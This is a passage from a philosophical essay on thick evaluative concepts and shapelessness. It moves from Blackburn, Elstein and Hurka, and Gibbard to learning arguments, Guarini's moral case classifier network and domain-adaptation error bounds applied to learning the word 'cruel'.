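"Fat" is also easy to separate from an attitude, because people can use the word without having one. "Pig-headed" is harder. In a 2013 passage that Kirchin quotes, Blackburn finds two dimensions in the word. One is being firm and slow to change one's mind, and the other is being so "unduly or inappropriately". An outsider could rank everyone in an office by how often they give way in an argument, but he would not know where on the ranking the pig-headed people begin. The insiders might not agree about it either, since one may call a colleague pig-headed while another admires her for her principles. Blackburn accepts that nobody can determine the extension of "pig-headed" without an evaluation, but he thinks that the two dimensions are clearly different and that this is all the separation he needs.

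### Elstein and Hurka on justice, courage and cruelty

Elstein and Hurka developed the pattern of analysis behind RA3, in which the description fixes only a general type of feature and evaluation selects within it. Their main example is distributive justice. One person thinks a just distribution of happiness is equal, and another thinks it is proportioned to merit. If "just" meant "equal, and good for being so" to the first and "proportioned to merit, and good for being so" to the second, they would have different concepts and could not be disagreeing about whether a particular distribution is just.

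Elstein and Hurka propose that a just distribution is one that is good because of some properties it has as a distribution, and that the meaning of "just" leaves open which properties these are. Two people can accept this definition and still disagree about the properties. But neither can argue that a distribution is just on the grounds that generous people brought it about, since that is not one of its properties as a distribution.

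To predict what either person will call just, an outsider must learn which properties of distributions that person thinks are good. This should be easy here, because equality is a simple non-evaluative property that he could identify from a few examples. So how hard a word's use is to predict depends on how complicated the insiders' standards are, not on whether its meaning leaves a gap for evaluation to fill.

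Dancy objected to this kind of analysis on the grounds that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part could always stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree, but in their example the neutral concept would be that of a distribution, which covers unjust distributions as well as just ones. This answers Dancy, because McDowell's outsider needed a neutral concept that applies to exactly the same things as "just".

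For virtues and vices, Elstein and Hurka use a second pattern, which places another thin evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans who died fighting the Persians at Thermopylae were courageous, on this account, because saving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives. Someone who dies refusing to hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy.

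Elstein and Hurka analyse cruelty in the same way, in answer to Putnam, who had argued that "causes deep suffering" could not be the descriptive part of "cruel". Surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that a cruel person causes some evil, either because he desires it or because he is indifferent to it. The surgeons neither desired the pain nor were indifferent to it, and wasting a great talent is an evil even if it doesn't hurt.

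Their account also fits the case of the forgotten party guest, if being left out is an evil and the host is indifferent to it. The difficulty is with "indifferent", since a host may care a little about the guest and still be cruel, and it is hard to say how little is too little without making another evaluation. Elstein and Hurka allow for this by combining their two patterns, so that a word's meaning can contain one evaluation and leave room for others.

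If they are right about the embedded evaluation, an outsider could learn a lot about courage from the insiders' judgements about other things. Suppose he wants to predict what the insiders will say about someone who enters a burning house to save the only copy of a manuscript. He may never have heard them discuss courage and manuscripts together, but if he knows that they spend heavily on libraries and still mourn a collection that burned down a century ago, he can guess that they will think the manuscript was worth a considerable risk. He would no longer be McDowell's outsider, because he would be trying to understand what the insiders value.

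Elstein and Hurka consider the objection that this gets the order backwards, because perhaps nobody can tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters for courage without first making judgements about courage. The same would be true of integrity, which involves sticking to a good goal despite temptations. They reply that, if so, a person could know that a goal is worth dying for and have no idea whether it is worth sticking to when offered money to give it up. It would also be a coincidence that the Spartans, who showed courage in fighting for Greece, would have shown integrity in refusing a bribe to abandon it. This reply is strong because the value of Greek civilisation explains both judgements, and an opponent who says that "good" works differently in each needs another explanation of why they go together.

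### Gibbard on "lewd"

Gibbard's analysis of "lewd", which he also published in 1992, uses a feeling he called "L-censoriousness" where Elstein and Hurka use "good" or "wrong". As they quote him, an act is lewd if L-censoriousness towards the agent is warranted because the act passes certain limits on sexual display. Passing these limits must generally warrant L-censoriousness, and any further reason why it does must concern sexual display in particular.

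The last condition excludes some acts that people would condemn for other reasons. If a man causes a crash by undressing on a motorway bridge, the danger to drivers does not make the display lewd, because people would blame him just as much if he had caused the crash by unrolling a large advertisement.

The descriptive part of this analysis rules out calling wife-beating or intellectual arrogance lewd, but it does not determine the limits on sexual display. For Gibbard, a person who says that a feeling is warranted is expressing her acceptance of norms for when to have the feeling, not stating a fact about the act. Two people who accept different norms can therefore disagree about whether a show is lewd while meaning the same thing by the word. To predict how either of them will apply it, an outsider has to find out which norms she accepts.

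Elstein and Hurka offer a simpler version, on which a lewd act is wrong because it somehow goes beyond limits on sexual display. This version needs only a familiar thin concept, but it seems too severe. Someone can call a joke at a hen party lewd, and even wince at it, without thinking it was wrong to tell it. The feeling in Gibbard's account fits this speaker better than a judgement of wrongness does.

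### The problem of specifying the attitude

Anyone who separates description from evaluation has to say what the evaluation is. If it is simply approval or disapproval, then "kind" and "just" both express approval, and only their descriptive content distinguishes them. If it is something more specific, such as the particular approval people feel for kindness, we may be unable to identify it without already having the concept of kindness.

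RA3 meets the first difficulty once someone specifies the general sort T. Roberts suggested that T has to do with showing concern for other people's feelings. Sitting up all night with a bereaved friend shows concern for her feelings and is good for that reason, but it is kind, not tactful. The description needs to be narrower, perhaps "managing what people say or notice so as to spare someone's feelings". This excludes the night with the friend and contains no evaluative word. It also does not settle when sparing someone's feelings is good, so the outsider still cannot use it to decide about the spinach. The bare attitude is therefore specific enough in this case, as long as the description is narrow enough to separate tact from kindness but not so narrow that it fixes the extension.

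Other concepts are more alike. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, lists both caution and prudence among the concepts that philosophers have regarded as thick. A cautious investor and a prudent one may buy the same bonds for the same reasons, and both words are usually favourable. The difference seems to be that a prudent investor is as careful as she ought to be, whereas a cautious one may be too careful. Elstein and Hurka could express this by adding another "good" or "ought" to the description of prudence. Kirchin thinks that adding separate evaluations like this will never be enough, because a person cannot tell which descriptions are relevant to a concept unless she sees the whole concept as evaluative. He may be right, but to show it he would need a pair of concepts that no combination of thin evaluations and descriptions could tell apart.

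Blackburn's example of "fat" requires a specific attitude. A doctor may be against fatness because she worries about her patients' hearts, but Pavarotti's voice would give her no reason to leave him out. He escapes the sneer only because it expresses contempt, which is hard to feel for someone one admires so much. But contempt doesn't presuppose the concept it helps to explain. People also feel contempt for cowards and cheats, and anyone can understand the feeling without knowing that some people direct it at fat people. Amusement is probably similar, since babies laugh at peekaboo long before they can judge that anything is funny.

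L-censoriousness is more of a problem. Elstein and Hurka describe it as a special feeling of shock and censure "that goes with finding something lewd". If this is the only way to identify the feeling, Gibbard's explanation of "lewd" is circular. An outsider could observe symptoms such as blushing, looking away or telling children to leave, but people also blush and look away when they walk in on someone in the bath, which they need not find lewd. If Gibbard instead used ordinary shock or disapproval and made it more specific with the words "sexual display", he would avoid the circularity, and his account would be close to Elstein and Hurka's.

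All four of Roberts's analyses also imply that a tactful act is good. But a confidence trickster can be extremely tactful with the widow he is robbing, and it sounds odd to say that his tact is good. A defender could answer that it is good in one respect. Roberts suggests that someone who thinks thick concepts have no parts should instead say that to call an act tactful is already to evaluate it, whether or not it is good in any way. This distinguishes the view from RA4, but it conflicts with most people's belief that a thick word is evaluative precisely because it praises or criticises. Roberts admits that her nonreductivist needs another account of what makes a concept evaluative. She suggests that one mark of evaluative concepts may be that people disagree about them in ways that nobody can settle by stipulation.

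### What still divides the two sides

Hare was confident that an outsider could predict the use of any thick word, but few later defenders of separation agree. Elstein and Hurka grant that people have to evaluate to determine the extension of an interesting thick concept. According to Blomberg, Gibbard finds it plausible that an outsider could not master some of these concepts, and Blackburn says so explicitly. So both sides can accept that a real observer who records only non-evaluative features will do badly with many thick words, and will do better once he learns what the insiders value or how they react.

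RA3 and RA4 still differ over an observer with unlimited time and cases. On RA3 he would eventually find the properties that make acts tactful, and on RA4 he would not, because there are none that all tactful acts share. People who think that thick concepts have no parts also expect him to fail, so no amount of evidence about the outsider's predictions could decide between their view and RA4. Such evidence also could not decide between Blackburn and a realist. Both allow that an evaluative word may be shapeless, but they disagree about whether the insiders are detecting a value or expressing an attitude.

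A different observer might provide more useful evidence. Suppose someone knows in detail what a community considers good and bad, and to what degree, but has never heard its members call anyone courageous. He is told only that courage means accepting harm for the sake of a greater good. If Elstein and Hurka are right, he should be able to predict most of what the community will say about the manuscript in the burning house. If judgements about courage have to come first, he will keep making mistakes until he has seen examples of courage.

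## How a learner with finitely many examples can go on

Children learn to apply "cruel" and "courageous" to new cases without first being told what their community values. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) argues that shapelessness is false because nobody could explain this ability if the acts each word applies to had no pattern in their non-evaluative features.

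Their target was moral particularism. Some particularists deny that there are any true moral principles, while others say only that moral thought does not depend on them. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) explains why the three philosophers thought particularists needed shapelessness. If all right acts shared a non-evaluative feature, such as maximising happiness, someone could state the principle that acts with this feature are right. Dancy, the best-known particularist, does not accept this account of his view, but the argument matters to anyone who believes in shapelessness.

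### The argument from learning

The argument concerns the word "right", though it would apply equally to "cruel":

1. People learn the word "right" from finitely many examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to indefinitely many acts that were not among the examples.
3. If right acts had no pattern in their non-evaluative features, nothing would explain this ability.
4. So right acts have such a pattern.

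Premise 1 is hard to deny, since nobody encounters every right act. Premise 2 allows that people make mistakes and that a competent speaker may call a new case indeterminate. Both sides can accept this premise, since particularists also believe that people are competent with moral words, although some experimental work suggests that people's moral judgements are less coherent than philosophers assume.

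In support of premise 3, Jackson, Pettit and Smith point out that moral judgements depend heavily on descriptive information. Someone learns that an act breaks a promise and judges the act wrong. She then learns that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she returns to her first judgement. As in Kirchin's chocolate case, each change of judgement follows a change in the described facts.

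This does not yet establish a pattern, because she might respond to unrelated facts each time. Premise 3 adds that if she did, she could not have learned how to judge new cases. If coin tosses had settled the verdicts, she would be guessing about every new case. Real learners do better than guessing, so something must connect the new cases with the old ones. It is less clear that the connection has to be a non-evaluative feature that all the cases share.

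The three philosophers allow the pattern to be very complicated. Tsu illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of games. Suppose there are only four games. The first and second share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. None of these features belongs to all four games, but every game has F1, F2 or F3. A learner can use this pattern to classify a new activity as a game if it has F2, for example, whereas the trivial property of being one of those four games cannot be extended to a fifth. However, because of Kovesi's objection about cannonballs, the features must be much more specific than "uses a ball".

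Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are. Someone who defends abortion and opposes infanticide has to explain the difference between them, and replying that there isn't one would be arbitrary. They think that if right acts had no common pattern, people who called them all "right" would be responding to a disordered collection. Tsu answers with the example of jade. Jadeite and nephrite have different structures and chemical compositions, yet people consistently apply "jade" to both and to nothing else.

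The example shows that a word can cover things with no single underlying nature, but not how anyone could learn a word whose extension has no pattern at all. There are only two minerals, and a student can learn to recognise each from samples. If cruelty is shapeless, "cruel" is more like a word for a thousand minerals, most of which the learner has never seen.

Supervenience cannot replace the premise about learning. It guarantees a long list of complete descriptions joined by "or", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides generally agree that such a list is not a moral principle. It includes too many irrelevant facts and does not explain why any of the acts are right.

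### Existing, statable and learnable patterns

If the argument succeeds, it shows that a pattern exists, but not that anyone could state it or that every observer could learn it from samples. People often confuse these claims.

Some patterns can be stated exactly but can't be learned from samples. A secure random-number generator, for example, runs a short program from a secret starting number. Anyone who knows the program and the starting number can work out the rest of the sequence, but an observer who sees only the output has no practical way to predict the next digit, even after seeing a million of them.

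People can also learn a pattern they can't state, as native speakers do with grammar. Weinberger (2024) makes a similar point about machine learning in *The Rise of Particulars*. A trained model often retains more of the complicated patterns in its data than a person can grasp, and can still apply them to new inputs.

This weakens an objection by the philosopher Jay Garfield, which Tsu endorses. Garfield argued that because people have limited minds, any pattern they learn must be short and clear. But nobody has produced a short, clear account of what games have in common, and Tsu takes this as good evidence that there isn't one. He thinks we can remain sceptical until someone explains how people could learn a pattern too complicated to state. Grammar shows that people do learn such patterns, whether or not anyone can explain how.

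Whether a pattern is learnable also depends on the learner, how many samples they get, and what features they can record. A child may learn "cruel" from a dozen cases because she already dislikes being hurt and can tell when others are upset. An outsider given the same cases, described in terms of movements and injuries, may not learn it. So even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that cruel acts share a non-evaluative pattern, McDowell could be right that an outsider would fail to find it, and wrong only about the reason.

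### A pattern that appears from within an outlook

McDowell and Dancy can agree that a learner recognises something the cases share, while denying that it is non-evaluative. Cruel acts have their cruelty in common, and a person can recognise it once she understands the outlook behind the word.

Tsu defends this reply with the example of an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese observers see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances and spot what they had in common without knowing why the term applies. He would then have no reason to expect people to use it of a daughter who turns down a job abroad to stay near her father. In the traditional story, the man is seventy and plays the child so that his parents will not feel old. Someone who knows this is much more likely to see that the term also applies to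 the daughter, even though her conduct looks nothing like a dance.

Tsu points out that McDowell said only that there need not be a non-evaluative pattern, whereas his opponents say that there must be one. If sharing an outlook can explain how people go on to new cases, the opponents' argument fails even if cruel acts do have such a pattern.

The learner has no special sense for detecting cruelty, and she learns about an act only through what she sees, hears and reads. Given her upbringing and the state of her brain, the non-evaluative facts presumably determine whether she will call it cruel. So there seems to be a non-evaluative pattern after all, consisting of the acts that people with her outlook would call cruel.

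This pattern exists, but it is a pattern in people's verdicts, which can be mistaken, and it depends on the people as well as on the acts. Premise 3 requires a different pattern. A woman can often predict what her brother will find funny by noticing what makes her laugh, without knowing what funny things have in common. Similarly, a learner who already shares some of the insiders' concerns can use them to judge new cases, and so doesn't have to get everything from the examples.

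However, children also learn much of their outlook from examples. A child may dislike pain early and without being taught, but she has to learn which foods are taboo. If she learns her community's concerns from finitely many cases, we can ask again how she applies those concerns to new ones. McDowell would probably answer that explanation has to stop at shared human reactions, as he thought Wittgenstein's number series showed. His opponents could reply that these reactions must themselves be responses to something.

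### Prototypes, defaults and networks

Perhaps learners can pick up a concept without finding anything that all its cases have in common. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. Dancy drew on her work to suggest that people learn a set of prototypical properties, which typical examples have and others may lack. Tsu adds that if people identified birds by a feature common to all of them, penguins should be no harder to identify than robins.

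Rosch's results are about how people recognise birds, and they are compatible with birds having a great deal in common, such as feathers, which even penguins have. It also isn't clear that categories based on prototypes lack a shared pattern. If a thing counts as a bird when it is close enough to the prototype, then closeness to the prototype is what all birds share. The particularist would have to say that, for "cruel", people cannot measure closeness, or decide how close is enough, without making an evaluation.

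A related proposal comes from the logician John Horty, who works on default reasoning. Someone who is told that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, but will withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. On this approach, being competent with "bird" means knowing such defaults and when they fail. A child might similarly learn that deliberately hurting someone is cruel by default, and that medical treatment is an exception. But she will later have to judge new cases, such as tattooists, strict piano teachers and people who end a relationship honestly. If the exceptions follow a pattern, then so does cruelty, and if they don't, the proposal hasn't explained how she recognises an exception she has never met.

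In 1999 Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without principles. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, a program adjusts these strengths whenever the network gives the wrong answer, and nobody writes a rule for the task itself. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, divides Dancy's suggestion into two parts: that a network could generalise from the cases it has learned to new ones, and that it could do so without using any general rules, principles or standards.

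Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that whatever a network detects is itself a pattern. This is trivially true in one sense, because a trained network's connection strengths determine an output for every possible input, and someone could list every input with its output. But the same would be true of a network that had memorised random verdicts. The reply becomes more informative when a network gives correct answers about many cases it did not see in training. Unless the network was lucky, the correct answers must be related to features in its input, and it has found at least part of that relation. Such a network would support the claim that a pattern exists, but Dancy could still say that learners don't need a stated principle to find it.

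Particularists who like neural networks can still give rules some role. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts networks as models of thought but argues that people need rules to solve moral problems together. Tsu agrees in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed*, but replies that the rules Clark has in mind only summarise moral judgements. A summary such as "lying is usually wrong" helps two people discuss a case, but the person using it may have judged the earlier lies without it.

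### Classifying new cases without a general rule

In *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005), Gilbert Harman argues that a person can be justified in a particular moral judgement without basing it on any exceptionless general principle, even one she accepts only tacitly. He uses an idea from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how to learn from data. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had distinguished induction, in which a learner uses old cases to form a general rule and then applies the rule, from transduction, in which she goes directly from the old cases to verdicts on some particular new ones.

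Suppose a newcomer to a town wants to know when it is rude to arrive late for dinner. Her host tells her that 2 minutes late is fine and 30 minutes late is rude. She then has to judge seven other guests, who arrived 5, 8, 12, 15, 18, 33 and 40 minutes late. If she reasons by induction, she might put the boundary halfway between the host's two examples, at 16 minutes, and conclude that the guest who was 18 minutes late was rude.

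If she uses transduction, she looks at all seven arrivals before she classifies any of them. She assumes that if one arrival is rude, any later one is too. The boundary could be at infinitely many points between 2 and 30 minutes, but it could divide these seven guests in only six ways. She chooses the division with the widest gap between the last polite arrival and the first rude one, which is the 12 minutes between 18 and 30, so the guest who was 18 minutes late was not rude. Since no guest arrived 25 minutes late, she doesn't need to decide whether that would be rude.

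When the newcomer uses transduction in this sense, the new cases help to determine how she classifies them. A learner who only copied the verdict on the most similar old case would already have a verdict for every possible arrival time, and in this example she would also put the boundary at 16 minutes.

Harman argues that transduction can be more effective than inductive generalisation, and can therefore be reasonable, in ethics as elsewhere. He adds that whether people actually reason this way is a difficult empirical question. If he is right, a person doesn't need a tacit principle to be justified in calling an act cruel.

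Transduction still needs a pattern. The newcomer's method works if guests fall into two groups, those with a small delay and those who did not bother to be on time. If the gap between 18 and 30 minutes exists only because of the bus timetable, she can learn nothing about manners from it. If someone had labelled arrivals rude at random, neither method would do better than guessing. Harman's argument therefore lets particularists answer the claim that learners must infer a general rule, but not the claim that the cases must have something in common.

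### An early test by machine

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building a small network that he called the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include at least one motive or consequence, drawn from six motives and eight consequences. The network should output 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is impermissible. For example, it should output −1 when Jill kills Jack to make money, and 1 when she kills him to defend herself and the innocent, and saves many innocent lives.

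The network receives a case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that build up a representation of the case, 24 units that store the hidden units' previous state, and one output unit. Guarini compared two ways of training it: having it give a verdict only after receiving the whole case, and having it classify the case as the phrases came in. The second method was always faster, and it worked for some networks that the first could not train. A parent might teach a child in a similar way, by saying that pushing someone over is wrong and then that it was all right this time because a car was coming. The number of examples a learner needs may depend a great deal on whether the teacher shows which facts make a difference.

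In the 2013 simulations, Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Some of these were variations on an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, which she compared to pregnancy after rape. In her example, a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if disconnected. The network learned from four cases that allowing someone to die is permissible when it brings freedom from an imposed burden, and from four others that killing for the same result is impermissible. It gave the corresponding verdict in all 66 test cases of these two kinds, 33 of each.

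The network also gave sensible verdicts on cases simpler than those in its training set. All 59 training cases included a motive or a consequence, but it classified "Jack kills Jill", which has neither, as impermissible. This is a modest achievement, since the network was trained to judge cases part-way through, which may have come close to teaching it the answer.

These results support the first part of Dancy's suggestion, but Guarini thinks they count against the second. Dancy is a holist about reasons, so he thinks a fact that counts in favour of one act may count against another or not matter at all. For example, a remark's humour may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral. But in the network, each feature seemed to push in a constant direction, although the strength of the push could vary. Killing and revenge moved a case towards impermissible, and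 self-defence and freedom from an imposed burden moved it towards permissible. Guarini calls a principle that describes such a constant push a contributory standard. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he had already used similar simulations to question whether networks support Dancy, and emphasised standards that are "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough to state.

Guarini found a less expected result in the network's internal representations, which place each case at a point in a space with 24 dimensions, one for each hidden unit. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and thereby avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the killing as impermissible, but the case's point was nearer to the permissible cases, by a distance measure that accounts for how spread out each group is. Guarini suggests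 that something similar may happen in a person who condemns abortion after rape, sees its similarity to unplugging the violinist, and changes her mind.

The network arrived at these similarities by learning to give the right verdicts, without being given any information about which cases were similar. A learner may therefore not need to know which resemblances matter before she begins. Still, the result depends on the chosen measure of distance, and Guarini says that a different one might be better.

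Dancy could reply that a contributory standard describes what the network does, but the network doesn't use it, just as a ball doesn't use the equation that describes its path. Guarini partly agrees, since he says the standards are only implicit in the connection strengths. A more serious limitation is that the cases were so simple. They were built from fourteen motives and consequences, and the training verdicts fit a few general tendencies, so it isn't surprising that a statable pattern describes the result. Someone who trained a network on the chocolate case and its variations might find that the same fact counted for an act in some cases and against it in others.

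Unlike McDowell's outsider, the network also did not have to learn that the colour of Jack's shirt is irrelevant, because its designer had already decided which facts about a killing matter. Some of the phrases it received, such as "the innocent" and "imposed burden", are arguably evaluative themselves. Its test cases mostly recombined phrases from its training cases, whereas a child who has learned "cruel" from a kicked dog and a pinch has to recognise that not inviting someone to a party can also be cruel.

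## How far the argument corresponds to out-of-distribution generalization

A child who recognises that the party is cruel is judging a case unlike any in her lessons. Machine-learning researchers study this ability in learned systems as out-of-distribution generalization, which is how well a system performs on cases drawn from a different distribution than its training cases. With their theory, we can state some parts of McDowell's argument more exactly than he did, but other parts have no counterpart in it.

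### Training cases and test cases

A distribution specifies how likely each kind of case is. The learner's examples come from the training distribution, and the cases it must judge afterwards come from the test distribution. A rule's expected error under a distribution is the probability that the rule misjudges a case picked at random from that distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on one group of users' messages and then used for someone new. The new user receives different email, even if people agree about what spam is.

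A rule can do well in training because it relies on a cue that happens to go with the right answer there. Suppose a learner has studied 1,000 acts in homes and playgrounds. Of the 500 that inflict pain, 475 are cruel. Of the 500 that don't, 25 are cruel. The rule "an act is cruel if, and only if, it inflicts pain" is right about 475 acts in each group, or 95% of the total.

The learner then judges 1,000 acts in a hospital. Of these, 800 involve inflicting pain, and 80 of the 800 are cruel, such as handling a patient roughly because he complains. Of the 200 painless acts, 20 are cruel, such as ignoring a frightened patient who calls for help. The rule is right about only 260 acts, the 80 cruel painful ones and the 180 painless ones that are not cruel, so its error rate rises from 5% to 74%. Someone who thought that nothing in the hospital was ever cruel would be right about 900 acts but would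 miss all 100 cruel ones.

In the hospital, 10% of the painful acts are cruel and so are 10% of the painless ones, so pain is no evidence of cruelty there. "Cruel" means the same thing in both places. Pain was correlated with cruelty in the playground because hardly anyone there was treating an illness.

In a set of lecture slides, Tian (2024) distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes between training and test, from posterior drift, where the labels for the same inputs change. Which of these happens in the hospital depends on how the learner describes cases. If she records only pain, the labels seem to drift, because 95% of painful acts used to be cruel and now 10% are. If she also records what people are trying to do, using a needle to diagnose an illness gets the same verdict at home and on the ward, and is just more common on the ward. Supervenience implies that the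 correct verdict never drifts if the descriptions are complete enough and include the context that sets the standard.

A simulated agent can pick up a misleading cue in the same way. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) considers an agent whose duty to rescue someone from drowning can conflict with its duty not to push people off a bridge. If the agent infers the priority of these duties from what happens in the simulation, it may rely on a peculiarity of that simulation, such as how long people there take to drown. The proposed remedy is to teach the agent explicitly which reasons to endorse and which duty has priority, so that the ranking does not depend on such peculiarities. But the agent still needs a way to recognise when a person needs rescuing, which a list of duties does not provide.

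### A bound on the error in new cases

Ben-David and colleagues asked when a rule that does well in training will also do well in the test. Their answer concerns a class of available rules, meaning all the rules that the learner could end up with. For any rule h in the class:

- test error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any available rule achieves, when one adds its error in training to its error in the test. The quantity d measures how different the two distributions look to this class of rules. To find it, one takes two available rules and compares how often they disagree in training with how often they disagree in the test. One then looks for the pair with the biggest difference between these two rates, and doubles that difference. (When a researcher estimates d from samples, the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

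The proof starts with h*, the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a test case, then either h* is wrong about it too, or the two rules disagree about it. So the test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree in the test. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most half of d. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors. The test error of h is therefore at most its training error plus half of d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the training and test errors of h*.

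A learner who records only whether someone inflicted pain has four rules available:

| Rule | Error in training | Error in hospital | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful acts are cruel | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Painless acts are cruel | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
| Every act is cruel | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| No act is cruel | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The rule that classifies nothing as cruel has the lowest combined error, 0.60, so λ is 0.60. Painful acts make up 50% of the training cases and 80% of the hospital cases, so half of d is 0.30. For the rule that painful acts are cruel, the bound is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.95, and the rule's actual error in the hospital is 0.74. A guarantee of at most 95% error is of little use, but most of the bound comes from λ, which is large because no rule about pain alone does well on both the training cases and the hospital cases.

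Researchers can estimate d without knowing any of the correct verdicts, by training a second system to tell the two sets of cases apart. They cannot estimate λ this way, because it depends on which test cases are cruel. If McDowell's outsider followed the insiders into the hospital, he would be in the same position. He could see that the hospital was very unlike the playground, but he would not know whether any rule he could state worked in both places until he had heard the insiders' verdicts in the hospital.

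### Shapelessness as a large λ

If cruel acts have no non-evaluative resemblance, we should not expect a non-evaluative rule that fits the old cases to fit new ones of a different kind. λ will be large however many training cases the learner studies. Ben-David and colleagues say that the learner then cannot hope to find a good rule by training on the old cases alone. This is the closest thing in their theory to shapelessness, because the problem comes from the available rules and more examples would not fix it.

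If the class of rules includes the bank's loan formula, by contrast, λ is zero, and the observer fails only because he cannot find the formula. So λ distinguishes his case from that of an outsider whose class of rules contains no such rule.

Some evaluative words have a small λ. Croom quotes Gibbard's example of an invented tribe, the Kumi, who glory in killing outsiders in the face of danger and call such killings "gopa". An observer who had only seen them fight with spears could predict which killings they would call gopa in a war with guns. The prediction is easy because Gibbard stipulated the pattern, and it is an open question how many real words resemble "gopa".

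A large λ does not establish shapelessness, because it may only show that the vocabulary is poor. Suppose the learner also records whether the person causing pain did so in order to treat the one who felt it. The same 2,000 acts now fall into three kinds:

| Kind of act | In training | In hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Painful treatment | 20, none cruel | 720, none cruel |
| Other infliction of pain | 480, of which 475 cruel | 80, all cruel |
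| No pain inflicted | 500, of which 25 cruel | 200, of which 20 cruel |

The rule "inflicting pain is cruel unless it is treatment" makes 30 mistakes on the training cases and 20 on the hospital cases, so λ falls from 0.60 to 0.05. The extra feature makes it possible to describe a resemblance that could not be described with the original features.

However, the bound hardly improves. Painful treatments are 2% of the training cases and 72% of the hospital cases, so half of d rises to 0.70. The bound for the new rule is 0.03 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.78, although its actual error in the hospital is only 0.02. For the old rule, which is still available, the bound is 0.80 and the actual error is 0.74. The theory therefore gives nearly the same guarantee for both rules, even though the new one is far more accurate in the hospital.

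The two rules give different verdicts on only 20 of the 1,000 training acts, so the training cases also do little to separate them. A learner who dismisses those 20 injections and splinter removals as oddities will keep the old rule. A child who understands why people mind cruelty will probably see that they matter, even if she has met only one or two. Grasping the point of a concept could serve as a very good inductive bias, which in machine learning is a tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the examples about equally well.

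*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends a bias of this sort for systems that learn what people want from what they do. It suggests that such a system should assume that people use their limited time and attention rationally, and should look for the purposes behind their behaviour instead of the simplest mechanism that would produce it. The system may then learn what someone was aiming at even if she gave up on her plan halfway. McDowell's outsider, by contrast, observes behaviour without looking for its purpose.

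### What supervenience guarantees

The learner could enrich her vocabulary until she had a complete non-evaluative description of every act, and could allow herself any function from descriptions to verdicts. By supervenience, one of those functions gives the correct verdict on every possible act, so λ is zero. McDowell can accept this, but shapelessness then has to be the claim that λ is large for every class of rules of some more limited kind.

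The unlimited class is also useless to a learner. If no complete description in the test ever occurred in training, the class contains two rules that agree about every training case and disagree about every test case. Half of d is then 1, so the bound allows a test error of up to 100%. Kindness decided by coin tosses is an extreme example, because λ is zero there too. For this reason, Ben-David and colleagues work with classes of limited complexity, for which a sample can show how different two distributions are.

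The number of combinations grows very quickly. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar with 30 ingredients. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but disgusting together, so in the worst case the only way to find the best salad is to consider all 1,073,741,823 of them, which would take about 34 years at one per second. Learning a word is a different task from choosing a salad, but if facts about an act combined as unpredictably as these ingredients, a learner who recorded 30 yes-or-no facts would face a similar number of cases and need a separate verdict for each. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Since people learn "kind" in a few years without being perfect at it, either the facts combine more regularly than this or people bring something to the examples that helps them learn.

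The theory does not determine which classes of rules contain only real resemblances. Roberts would leave out long lists of descriptions joined by "or", whereas Kirchin would let them in. Once someone has chosen a class, the question of whether λ is large has a definite answer. But McDowell's opponents can always reply that a slightly richer class would have made λ small, as it did in the hospital case.

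### Queloz on whether values form a system

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a different reason to expect trouble with new evaluative cases. He starts from a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a "relatively simple web of truth". If so, a language model could fill gaps in its training data by inference. For example, a model that had read that Paris is west of Prague could infer that Prague is east of Paris. It could also find errors, because a false statement would eventually conflict with others it had better reason to accept.

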